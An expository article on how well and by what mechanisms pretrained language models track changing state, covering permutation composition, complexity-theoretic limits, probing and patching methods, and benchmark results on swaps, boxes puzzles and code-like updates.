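# How Well, and by What Means, Pretrained Language Models Track a Changing State

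## What does it mean for a language model to track state?

State tracking means working out how things stand after a series of changes. Readers do it when they remember who has left the room in a story, and programmers do it when they step through code and note what each variable holds. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of writing. Much of that writing is hard to continue correctly without knowing the current situation, but nobody gives the model a record of it. Researchers have therefore asked how well these models follow a changing situation, and by what internal means. They study this using puzzles about boxes and cups, lists of chess moves, and sequences of steps that only rearrange items.

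The state is how things stand after all changes so far. An update is one change to the state, such as a swap, a move, a removal or the assignment of a value. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) write this as qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where qₜ is the state after update t, σₜ is that update, and δ is a fixed rule. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the latest update, so someone who knows the arrangement after thirty changes can apply the thirty-first without remembering the earlier ones.

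### Cups, boxes and chess

Three cups stand in a row with a ball under the left one. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, and the ball ends up on the right. A watcher who missed the first swap would still point to the left cup.

The boxes puzzle comes from a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster built in 2023. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical item. Seven boxes have known contents, including an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. The text then describes putting a watch into Box 1, removing the jar from Box 2 and moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. When asked about Box 1, the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple. The jar's removal would matter only for a question about Box 2.

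In chess, the starting position is known and each move updates the state. *MET-Bench* (2025), a test of this kind, uses a notation in which "e2e4" means that the piece on e2 moves to e4. The notation doesn't name the piece, so only someone who knows the current position can tell what moved. The full state includes more than the positions of the pieces. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) also includes whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether a player may capture en passant, and two move counters.

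All three puzzles consist of a known starting state, a list of updates, and a question about all or part of the final state. Some are harder than others because their updates depend more on the current state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with lines of computer code. A program may set a variable only once, or set it again later to a new value, and in both cases the line contains the value. If a line adds five to the variable, the result depends on the old value. If it swaps two variables, each one's new value depends on what the other held. Swapping cups is like swapping variables, while putting a named watch into a numbered box is much closer to a plain assignment.

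### Permutations and parity

Mathematicians have a clean version of the cups puzzle. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, and the simplest one other than leaving everything in place is a swap of two of them. Take three objects in the order ABC and apply four swaps:

| Update | State | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | ABC | 0, even |
| swap positions 1 and 2 | BAC | 1, odd |
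| swap positions 2 and 3 | BCA | 2, even |
| swap positions 1 and 2 | CBA | 3, odd |
| swap positions 2 and 3 | CAB | 4, even |

One can also reach CAB without writing down the state after each swap. The first two swaps together move the front object to the back, whatever the objects are, and the last two do the same. Moving the front object to the back twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. Permutation composition means working out the single rearrangement that results from a sequence of rearrangements. The literature also calls this the word problem of a permutation group, where the "word" is the sequence. The order matters, since reversing the first two swaps would turn ABC into CAB after two steps instead of BCA.

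S3 is the set of all 6 rearrangements of three objects, and S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five. A random guess at the final order is therefore right one time in 6 for S3 and one time in 120 for S5.

Many sequences of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. This is the permutation's parity. The table reaches CAB in four swaps, and two would be enough (positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3), but three swaps can never produce it. Parity is much easier to track than the state itself, because it requires only a count of the odd updates, regardless of the order of the updates. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a light switch, where only an odd or even number of flips matters. Knowing only the parity halves the number of possible orders, to 3 in S3 and 60 in S5, so a model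 that tracks only parity can double the accuracy of blind guessing with very little information about where anything is.

Experimenters like permutation problems because they can generate as many sequences as they need, with exact answers, and because the problem is more general than it looks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) points out that one can translate many other state-tracking tasks into composing permutations of five or more objects.

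### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarizes how they compute. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention scores how relevant every position is to every other, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the positions it draws on. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Despite the name, it need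 not contain the state of the cups or the boxes, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden states over "Put the watch into Box 1" therefore cannot depend on a question that comes later. If the model has not computed the contents of Box 1 before the question, it must do so while processing it.

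Within a layer, the hardware processes all positions at once, but the layers run one after another. The number of sequential steps therefore equals the number of layers, however long the text is. This limits the obvious method of tracking state, in which each layer works out the state after one more update. A hundred swaps would take about a hundred layers, while a model such as OLMo 7B has 32. An older design, the recurrent neural network, avoids this limit. It carries one vector along the text and revises it at every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

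If a transformer handles more updates than it has layers, it cannot be simulating them one by one. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. One shortcut, the associative algorithm, merges neighbouring updates into longer and longer blocks, as in the two double swaps above.

### The theoretical limit

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least some set number of their inputs are 1. The class NC1 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two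 inputs each and whose depth grows at most logarithmically with the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision, where the number of bits in each internal value is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composition in S5 is complete for NC1, meaning that it lies in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. A fixed-depth, log-precision transformer that solved S5 at every length would therefore place S5, and all of NC1, in TC0. So if TC0 and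 NC1 differ, no such transformer exists.

The argument does not apply to every state-tracking task. Li and colleagues explain that S3 lies in TC0 because one can track the parity of the swaps and a count, modulo 3, of the three-way rotations, and neither needs a deep circuit. Difficulty also depends on the format. Merrill and colleagues show that chess in the two-square notation is as hard as S5. They construct a position in which twelve moves exchange two black pieces while White moves one piece back and forth. The proof needs this specially arranged position and games that ignore the repetition rule, so it concerns the worst case and tells us little about ordinary play. They also note that Kim and Schuster's boxes format is not complete for NC1, whereas a variant in which people trade coins with one another is. An error on the boxes puzzle therefore cannot, by itself, be attributed to the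 limit this theorem describes.

Even for S5, the result is easy to overstate, because it depends on an unproved conjecture and concerns exact solutions at unbounded length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may solve the same problems easily when the input is small. Their later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), proves that transformers with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can handle any task with finitely many states, including S5, on inputs of n tokens. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens (the paper gives 107 because it does not round up), and 80 layers are enough for more than 260,000. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Still, the S5 result does not imply that a 32-layer model must fail on twenty swaps, and the cause of such failures is an empirical question.

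### What answers, probes and patching can show

The simplest test is to ask for the final state and grade the answer. A high score at many lengths, on sequences the model cannot have seen, is good evidence that the model tracks the state somehow, but it does not show how. The score also means little unless it is compared with chance accuracy, the score of a guesser who ignores the updates. For five shuffled balls, chance accuracy is 1 in 120 for the full order and 1 in 5 for the place of one ball. On the boxes puzzle, repeating the initial description is correct whenever no update touched the box in question, so a model that ignores every update can score well if the test asks about too many untouched boxes. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which asks models to write out chess positions, treats success as strong evidence of tracking but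 failure as inconclusive, because a formatting error can spoil an otherwise correct answer.

Researchers examine a model's hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from them. Training the probe does not change the model. They collect hidden states from a given layer on many sequences, train the probe to predict the current order of the objects (or only its parity), and measure its accuracy on held-out sequences. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in a form a simple classifier can read. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

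Probes also need baselines. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, a box holds at most three of a hundred possible objects, so a probe that always answers "not in the box" is right at least 97 percent of the time. They therefore report accuracy separately for the objects that the text mentions. They also train three sets of probes. The first predicts which box each object is in, the second whether an object is in the box that the question names, and the third whether the text mentions the object at all. The second set could succeed on a model where the first fails, and then it would be wrong to credit the model with a running record of all seven boxes.

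A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers use activation patching, in which they overwrite hidden states with those from another input and check whether the output changes. For example, the four swaps from before end in CAB, but if the first swap exchanges positions 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, they end in BCA. Researchers can run the model on this second version and, at one chosen layer, replace some of its hidden states with those from the first version. If the answer changes from BCA to CAB, the output depends on something in the replaced states that carries the effect of the first swap.

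Li and colleagues measure the shift as a fraction. For each run they take the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. They then compute

(patched run − altered run) / (original run − altered run).

A value near 1 means the patch restored the original answer, and a value near 0 means it had no effect. Repeating the measurement at every layer and for progressively longer stretches of the sequence shows where the relevant information is at each stage of the computation.

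Patching supports causal claims that probing cannot. It shows which activations a model's output depends on, but this doesn't fully identify the algorithm, because two different algorithms can produce the same pattern of dependence. Li and colleagues call the patterns they look for "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithm in question, and their conclusions are strongest where a pattern rules an algorithm out.

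### Whose state tracking, and with how much writing

What an experiment shows about state tracking depends on how the model was trained. A pretrained model is one tested as its developer released it after general training. A fine-tuned model has had further training on the task, and a model trained from scratch began with random weights and was trained only on the task. Experiments that train from scratch show what the transformer design can learn from the task alone. Experiments on pretrained models show what models have learned from ordinary text, but they are less controlled because the experimenter seldom knows exactly what was in the training data.

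Fine-tuned models fall in between, and their results are the easiest to misread. In their standard experiment, Li and colleagues start from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, and train it further on 90 percent of a million sequences of a hundred permutations each, with the correct state as the target after every update. Ordinary text never provides that supervision, so if the tuned model uses a neat algorithm, the algorithm may have come from the tuning. Pretrained models sometimes reuse existing mechanisms when fine-tuned on a related task, so the finding could carry over, but Li and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanisms operate when a model reads about a situation in natural language. Tang and colleagues study that case directly, using released models without further training.

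The last condition is whether the model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each written token goes back in as input, which starts a new pass through all the layers. This breaks the assumption behind the TC0 result, as Merrill and Sabharwal note. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain that depth limits the number of successive steps in a direct answer, and that writing T tokens raises this limit to T. They prove that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the sequence is enough for S5. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion for all tasks with finitely many states. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC0 if it writes only logarithmically many steps.

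*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes an S5 task that shows how different the two tests are. Five variables hold five objects, the prompt lists a series of swaps, and in the plainest format the model writes down all five variables after each swap. At each step, the model only has to find the next swap in the list, copy its own last line and exchange two entries. A high score is evidence that the model can reliably repeat one update many times when the state is written out, but not that it could have held the state internally and answered at once.

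## Can pretrained models compose permutations?

Pretrained models that must answer directly can compose about two swaps, and even the best tested so far solve two-swap problems only about half the time. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Four numbered boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps of box positions. After three worked examples, the model must give the final place of all four letters. In one condition it may write only the answer line, and in another it writes out the full arrangement after every swap. There are 24 possible orders, so chance accuracy is about 4 percent. The table gives some of the results for Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families.

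| Model | Direct answer, 2 swaps | Direct answer, 4 or more swaps | Written steps, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 5% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 5% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 4% | 99.7% |

The results in the middle column are worse than they look, because every test sequence has an even number of swaps and guessing from parity alone would be right one time in 12. Twelve models were reasonably good at the task when they wrote out the steps, but when they answered directly, their accuracy on four or more swaps averaged 4.1 percent. That is half the accuracy of guessing from parity, so they do not seem to have used even that.

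The scores in the last column come from repeating a single update many times. To check this, Xin replaced one arrangement in a partly written solution with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. In 99.6 percent of cases, Qwen3-14B continued from the wrong arrangement and gave the answer that followed from it, so it was taking the state from the written solution.

### Earlier tests with cups and hands

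The contrast between the two conditions had already appeared in an older model, GPT-3. In 2023, *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues) tested GPT-3 on the game of three cups and a ball. Each prompt contained 30 solved games and represented the state as a list such as [False, True, False], where True marks the cup over the ball. In the plainest version, the model read all the swaps and then completed the final list. In the second, it read all the swaps and then wrote out the intermediate states, and in the third, it wrote the new state immediately after each swap. Accuracy fell as the number of swaps grew, but the third version was the most accurate, by a margin that increased with more swaps. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its scores are now only of historical interest.

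Another early test is the shuffled-objects task in BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models. It describes people who trade objects in pairs and asks where one object ends up. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that the number of trades varied too little and extended the range to zero through ten. In their version, HandSwap, one person starts with an apple, another with a banana and a third with nothing. Two people at a time swap what they are holding, and the model must say what one person has at the end. With three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time.

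Rezaee and colleagues added a control that many such tests lack, a "stateless" baseline that ignores every swap and answers from the starting description. They ran 50 sequences on five models, all of them old by now. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the models:

| Number of swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
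| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100% | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stateless baseline | 100% | 35% | 40% | 37% | 40% | 34% |

Rezaee and colleagues conclude that even the models that fail on longer sequences still track the state to some extent. On HandSwap, this holds for the first one or two swaps. From three swaps on, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B without reasoning are about as accurate as the baseline, given a standard error of roughly seven points with 50 sequences.

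GPT-4o, an apparent exception, probably got its perfect scores in this condition by reasoning visibly rather than answering directly, so they belong with the results for visible reasoning. Nothing in this condition prevented it from reasoning, although it wasn't told to. On a related task, the length of its answers correlated with the number of updates almost as strongly without the instruction to reason (0.85) as with it (0.91). For GPT-3.5 the correlation was 0.03.

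### How copying can pass for tracking

The stateless baseline does poorly on HandSwap because a few swaps among three people soon move everything, but it does much better when the question concerns something the updates didn't change. In the sister task, LinearWorld, people stand in a line and swap places, and the model must say whether one person is to the left or right of another. With five people in the line, many pairs keep their original order after a swap. Asking about random pairs therefore made Llama 3 70B, when not told to reason, look considerably better than it was. After one swap, it was right 72 percent of the time on random pairs and 50 percent when Rezaee and colleagues asked only about pairs whose order had changed. After four swaps, the figures were 80 and 62 percent.

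The stricter questions are also flawed. If the order has always changed, the correct answer is always the reverse of the starting order, so a model that always gave the reverse would score 100 percent. It is safer to ask for the whole state, as Xin does, or to mix changed and unchanged cases and report them separately.

A model can also copy the last update. On streams of S5 permutations, this gives the right answer after one update, because the first update and the resulting state are the same permutation. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter model without visible reasoning typically copied the last update, and it was right on only 3 of 100 sequences of two updates. Copying can succeed by luck even on long sequences. In one of Lee's five documents with 1,000 swaps, everybody ends up where they started,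 so copying the starting arrangement would give the right answer.

### Four kinds of update

A third task from Rezaee and colleagues suggests that these failures have to do with swaps in particular, rather than with any long list of updates. In Lights, pressing a switch turns certain lights on or off whatever their previous status, so only the last press that affects a room matters. Llama 3 70B, not told to reason, was right 90 percent of the time after two presses, 88 percent after five and 68 percent after ten. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the model was still above chance after ten presses, while on HandSwap it had dropped to chance well before that length. In LinearWorld, the same model scored 88 percent after ten moves when people moved a given number of steps to the left or right, but only 56 percent after ten swaps. Such moves can be added up for each person separately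 and in any order, and models do this in their written answers.

The tasks differ in wording and in their number of rules, so the comparison is loose. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* makes a controlled one with a benchmark called StateBench. Its four levels match the four kinds of code line described earlier:

| Level | Example | What the final value of x depends on |
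|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | let x = 4 | the only value x ever gets |
| aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | the last value written to x |
| soluble | x = (x + 5) mod 12 | every increment since the last plain assignment |
| general | x, y = y, x | every swap that moved the value now in x |

The names come from algebra. A monoid is a set of updates, including one that changes nothing, with an associative rule for combining any two of them into one. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite monoid can be built as a cascade of simple parts, loosely as every whole number is a product of primes. The r-trivial level needs only a switch that can flip once and never flips back. The aperiodic level needs flip-flops, which store the last value written to them. The soluble level adds counters modulo a prime number. The general level also needs certain groups that don't break down any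 further. S5 contains one of these groups, but S3 does not, because it breaks down into the parity and modulo-3 counters described earlier.

The dividing line that matters most for the experiments runs between the second and third levels. A monoid is aperiodic if for every update u there is some number n such that doing u n times has the same effect as doing it n + 1 times, or uⁿ = uⁿ⁺¹. Setting x to 4 meets this condition with n = 1, because a second assignment of the same value changes nothing. A swap never meets it. Two swaps of the same pair cancel out, three are equivalent to one, and the effect alternates forever. Adding 5 modulo 12 comes back to its starting point after twelve repetitions and then goes round again. Updates of these two kinds are periodic, and anyone tracking them has to know how many times they occurred. (Formal language theorists know the aperiodic level as the star-free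 languages, the sets of strings one can describe without an operator for unlimited repetition.)

Periodicity makes the answer depend on far more of the text. A plain assignment overwrites the variable's earlier value, so a mistake about that value no longer matters. After an increment, a variable that was one too high is still one too high (modulo 12). A swap only moves the mistake to another variable. In a sequence of only swaps, replacing any one with a different swap always changes the final arrangement.

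StateBench measures this as sensitivity, which depends on the number of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final output. In theory, that number grows in proportion to sequence length for periodic problems and more slowly for aperiodic ones. In the test data, the median sensitivity is 0.08 at the first two levels, 0.76 at the soluble level and 0.75 at the general level. It stays below 1 at the upper levels partly because those sequences also contain some plain assignments. In CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, StateBench finds many programs with very low sensitivity and many with very high sensitivity. It takes this as a sign that models need periodic tracking to understand ordinary code.

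### One sequence in four versions

Each StateBench problem starts as a general sequence that mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. A swap takes three lines, because the program has to park one value in a temporary variable. The researchers then rewrite the lines to get the other three versions. Here is a small example with values modulo 10, in which a starts at 3, b at 5 and the temporary variable t at 0:

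| Line | General | Soluble | Aperiodic | r-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 7 | a = 7 | a = 7 | a = 3 |
| 2 | t = a | t = t + 7 | t = 7 | t = 0 |
| 3 | a = b | a = a + 8 | a = 5 | a = 3 |
| 4 | b = t | b = b + 2 | b = 7 | b = 5 |
| Final a, b, t | 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 7 | 3, 5, 0 |

The versions have the same number of variables, and each line changes the same variable in every version, so neither factor can explain a difference in scores. The first three columns also end in the same state. The versions differ in how much the reader has to work out. In the aperiodic version, the last line that assigns to a variable contains the answer for that variable. In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so copying the initial state is always right. High scores at these two levels are therefore evidence that a model can find the right line in a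 long text, but not that it can combine updates. Only the upper two levels are relevant to the question of permutations.

The fixed test set has sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments over 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, with 2,720 samples per condition and a median length of 49 assignments. The longest chain in which each value depends on the one before has about 32,100 links at the general level and 21,300 at the soluble level. Only the samples with 8 or 16 variables need the full general level. Swaps among two or four variables are soluble in the strict sense, because rearrangements of up to four objects break down into counters.

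Each sample comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, so random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. The same sequence appears in six formats: as integer code, as instructions for filling spreadsheet cells, as cubes to paint, as people moving between rooms, as coloured status lights, and in the style of RULER, a test of long-context retrieval that scatters "magic numbers" through an unrelated essay. In the rooms format, a copy instruction reads "Taylor moves to Bob's current location", and Taylor serves as the temporary variable.

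### Results for open models

The main open models in the study are Olmo-3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo-3-Hybrid 7B, which combines attention with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. Both were trained on the same dataset, in sequences of up to 8,000 tokens at first and up to 64,000 later. The researchers also pretrained several smaller models on that dataset. They tested all the models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and reported each model's best score across the six formats.

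At the r-trivial level, every model did well except the smallest transformer, with 275 million parameters, which fell to chance on inputs longer than its original pretraining texts. At the aperiodic level, the two 7B models reached about 90 percent accuracy, and all models lost accuracy as the text grew, slowly within the first 8,000 tokens and noticeably after that. At the general level, every model was at chance at every length, even on the shortest sequences, which have only eight assignments, enough for two complete swaps.

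Format made a large difference at the easier levels. Small models were almost perfect on r-trivial sequences in the RULER style and close to chance on the same sequences written as spreadsheet instructions. The 7B models also did better on long sequences in the RULER style. A low score in a single format may therefore mean only that the model had trouble reading the instructions. That does not explain the results at the general level, where even the best of six formats was no better than guessing. The paper's appendix appears to contain an error. It prints one sample in several formats, and every value in the integer-code answer is one too low, while the spreadsheet answer is correct. If the test data contain the same error, the integer-code scores are unreliable, but the other five formats still support the general-level result.

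The researchers also trained models of 275 million parameters from scratch on StateBench, using sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. At those lengths, transformers learned the first two levels but did not fully learn the general level. Transformers without position encodings got worse as soon as sequences were longer than in training, while those with rotary encodings, a common way of marking positions, kept working up to about ten times the training length. Models with Gated DeltaNet layers did much better, handling the first three levels almost perfectly up to 64,000 assignments and learning the general level at the training lengths. Those whose recurrent layers could reverse the sign of stored information (that is, whose update matrices could have negative eigenvalues) could also handle the general level on longer sequences, and the purely recurrent model did so up to roughly ten times the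 training length. Within the general level, all these models did worse on samples with higher sensitivity, and presenting the training data in order of rising sensitivity hardly helped.

Olmo-3-Hybrid has this kind of sign-reversing layer and is about 25 times larger than the hybrid that learned to track swaps when trained from scratch, so its design doesn't explain why it scored at chance after pretraining. More likely, predicting ordinary text did too little to teach it the skill, or didn't teach it to apply the skill to prompts like these. Direct training can make up for that in transformers too, since the small pretrained models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on permutations learned to compose them.

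### Results for frontier models

The test also covered four recent proprietary models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic sequences. On soluble and general sequences, their accuracy dropped as the input grew, reaching chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The median general prompt has 1,250 tokens and the median number of assignments is 49, so accuracy reaches chance somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand assignments. Each swap takes three assignments, so the number of swaps is at most a third of the number of assignments.

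These scores are not comparable with those of the open models. The frontier models had to generate the final state themselves, so guessing would score close to zero, while the open models picked from answer choices, where guessing scores 20 percent. An open model can also gain a few points by using partial knowledge to rule out one or two choices. The frontier models' success on shorter periodic sequences is more notable because their test was harder.

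How they succeed is less clear. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes them as reasoning models but gives no reasoning settings, and whether a model answers directly or first writes several thousand tokens of working makes the largest difference in this area. The results are best read as a measure of what the complete systems can do, not as evidence that any of these models composes swaps internally. The point at which accuracy collapses is not fixed either, because some frontier models with long visible reasoning solved all five of Lee's 1,000-swap documents.

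Strong models also have some trouble with permutations in mathematical notation. *PermuFormer* (2026) reports only moderate accuracy for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 algebra problems about permutations of 5, 8 or 11 objects, even though there was no limit on how much the models could write and Gemini sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens on one question. But the problems used a special syntax that the models had to learn from the prompt, and did not ask about a changing state. These results are therefore weaker evidence about state tracking than those on plain swaps of four letters, where the same kind of model can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy once it can write down each arrangement.

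## Can pretrained models follow objects through a text?

Pretrained models that answer directly can often follow one or two changes to a box of named objects, and large models sometimes follow several more. Most of the evidence comes from the boxes puzzle, which Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The puzzle's updates resemble plain assignments more than swaps, which models handle badly.

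### The boxes puzzle

One test item begins by listing the contents of seven boxes. The glass then moves from Box 6 to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, the guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6, milk goes into Box 4, and the mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3. The question is what Box 6 contains.

| Box | At the start | At the end | Updates to this box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | painting | 0 |
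| 1 | bell | bell | 0 |
| 2 | guitar | nothing | 1 |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg | 1 |
| 4 | chemical | chemical, glass, milk | 2 |
| 5 | disk, wire | disk, wire, gift | 1 |
| 6 | glass, knife | knife, guitar | 2 |

A full scenario has twelve updates. It includes a question about every box before the first update and after each update, for a total of 91 questions. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

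Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of updates to a box, because a model can answer correctly for untouched boxes, such as 0 and 1, by copying their initial descriptions. An update changes at most two of the seven boxes, so a single average would hide failures on the changed ones.

An earlier result had this problem. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained probes to read the contents of seven beakers from the hidden states of two language models, and the probes were right about 75 percent of the time. When Kim and Schuster reanalysed the data, they found that 62.7 percent of the beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9 percent ended up empty, which can be inferred just from an instruction to drain the beaker. On the remaining 12.4 percent, the probes were right only 3.1 percent of the time.

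Kim and Schuster used 100 common nouns for things that could plausibly be in any box, such as a book or a brain, and placed them at random so that a model couldn't guess the answer from word associations. They left out instructions to empty a box, because such an instruction would let a model ignore everything before it. They also made sure that no test item had the same number of objects in each box at the start as a worked example or a training item, because a model could otherwise reuse an old answer with new nouns.

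Chance accuracy also needs a careful definition, because random guesses from all the objects in the text would almost never be right. Kim and Schuster's stronger baseline picks zero to three objects from those that appear in the same clause as the box. For Box 6, these are the glass, the knife and the guitar. If each number of objects is equally likely, the baseline finds the right pair one time in 12. If it drew from all 13 objects in the text, it would find the pair one time in 312.

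### GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and T5

The 2023 results are now out of date, but they started the argument about code. Kim and Schuster gave each model two worked examples before the test item. They tested GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, and two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model tuned to follow instructions. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven updates to a box, it listed the contents correctly in more than 25 percent of cases.

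Flan-T5 scored close to zero on boxes whose contents had changed and high on the others, as it would if it copied the opening description. GPT-3 did much the same, but it also became worse at copying as more updates followed the description.

Kim and Schuster then made the puzzle harder for GPT-3.5. In one version, the test used different wording from the worked examples, with "container" for "box" and "place" for "put", and GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate after more than two updates. A second version included updates that move the contents of one box to another without naming them, so the model has to keep track of what was in the first box. A third version dropped adjectives where the current state made them unnecessary, so "the brain" could mean the big brain or the small one, depending on which was in the box. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on the second and third versions, but its lead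 shrank rapidly as the number of updates grew.

Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on a lot of code and with human feedback. A comparison of six related models suggested that the code explained its better tracking. A GPT-3.5 version trained on code but without feedback tracked objects better than the GPT-3 versions, including those that had learned from human demonstrations and ratings. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the training to confirm that code was the cause.

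Smaller models could learn the puzzle through fine-tuning. T5-base became almost perfect on new scenarios, while the same network trained from random weights nearly always answered that the box was empty. When fine-tuned only on scenarios with at most two updates, T5-base was still right in more than 45 percent of cases on longer ones. It did no better than the baseline when the test scenarios were both longer and differently worded. T5 had therefore learned something more general than memorized answers, but what it learned was still tied to the wording of the training data.

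### Does training on code help?

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the code hypothesis on open models. They compared each base model with a version that its developer had trained further on code, pairing Llama 2 with Code Llama at three sizes, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma with CodeGemma. Small models often broke the answer format, so the researchers forced all outputs into the right pattern. That alone raised Llama 2 70B's overall score from 55 to 62 percent.

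The table gives accuracy by the number of updates to the box in question.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41% | 18% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Code Llama 7B | 91% | 14% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 77% | 25% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Code Llama 13B | 96% | 61% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99% | 72% | 44% | 31% | 22% |
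| Code Llama 70B | 99% | 77% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97% | 58% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma 7B | 96% | 46% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 91% | 54% | 22% | 14% | 7% |

The code-trained version did better after one or more updates in every pair, but the gain varied a lot. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama and for DeepSeek, the gain was largest after a single update. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it grew from 5 points after one update to 19 after four. Code Llama 7B gained little and stayed below the baseline on changed boxes, while DeepSeek-Coder, which is the same size, gained 49 points after one update. DeepSeek-Coder had trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Code Llama on 500 billion, so the amount of extra training may explain the difference. The test set has only 29 questions about boxes with seven updates, too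 few to rank the models on those questions.

Some of the lowest scores look like the result of only copying each box's initial contents. The original Llama 7B, which was not in the code comparison, scored 98 percent on untouched boxes, 0.7 percent after one update and 10.5 percent after two. A second update can undo the first, for example by removing an object that the first put in, so the initial contents are sometimes the right answer after two updates but not after one.

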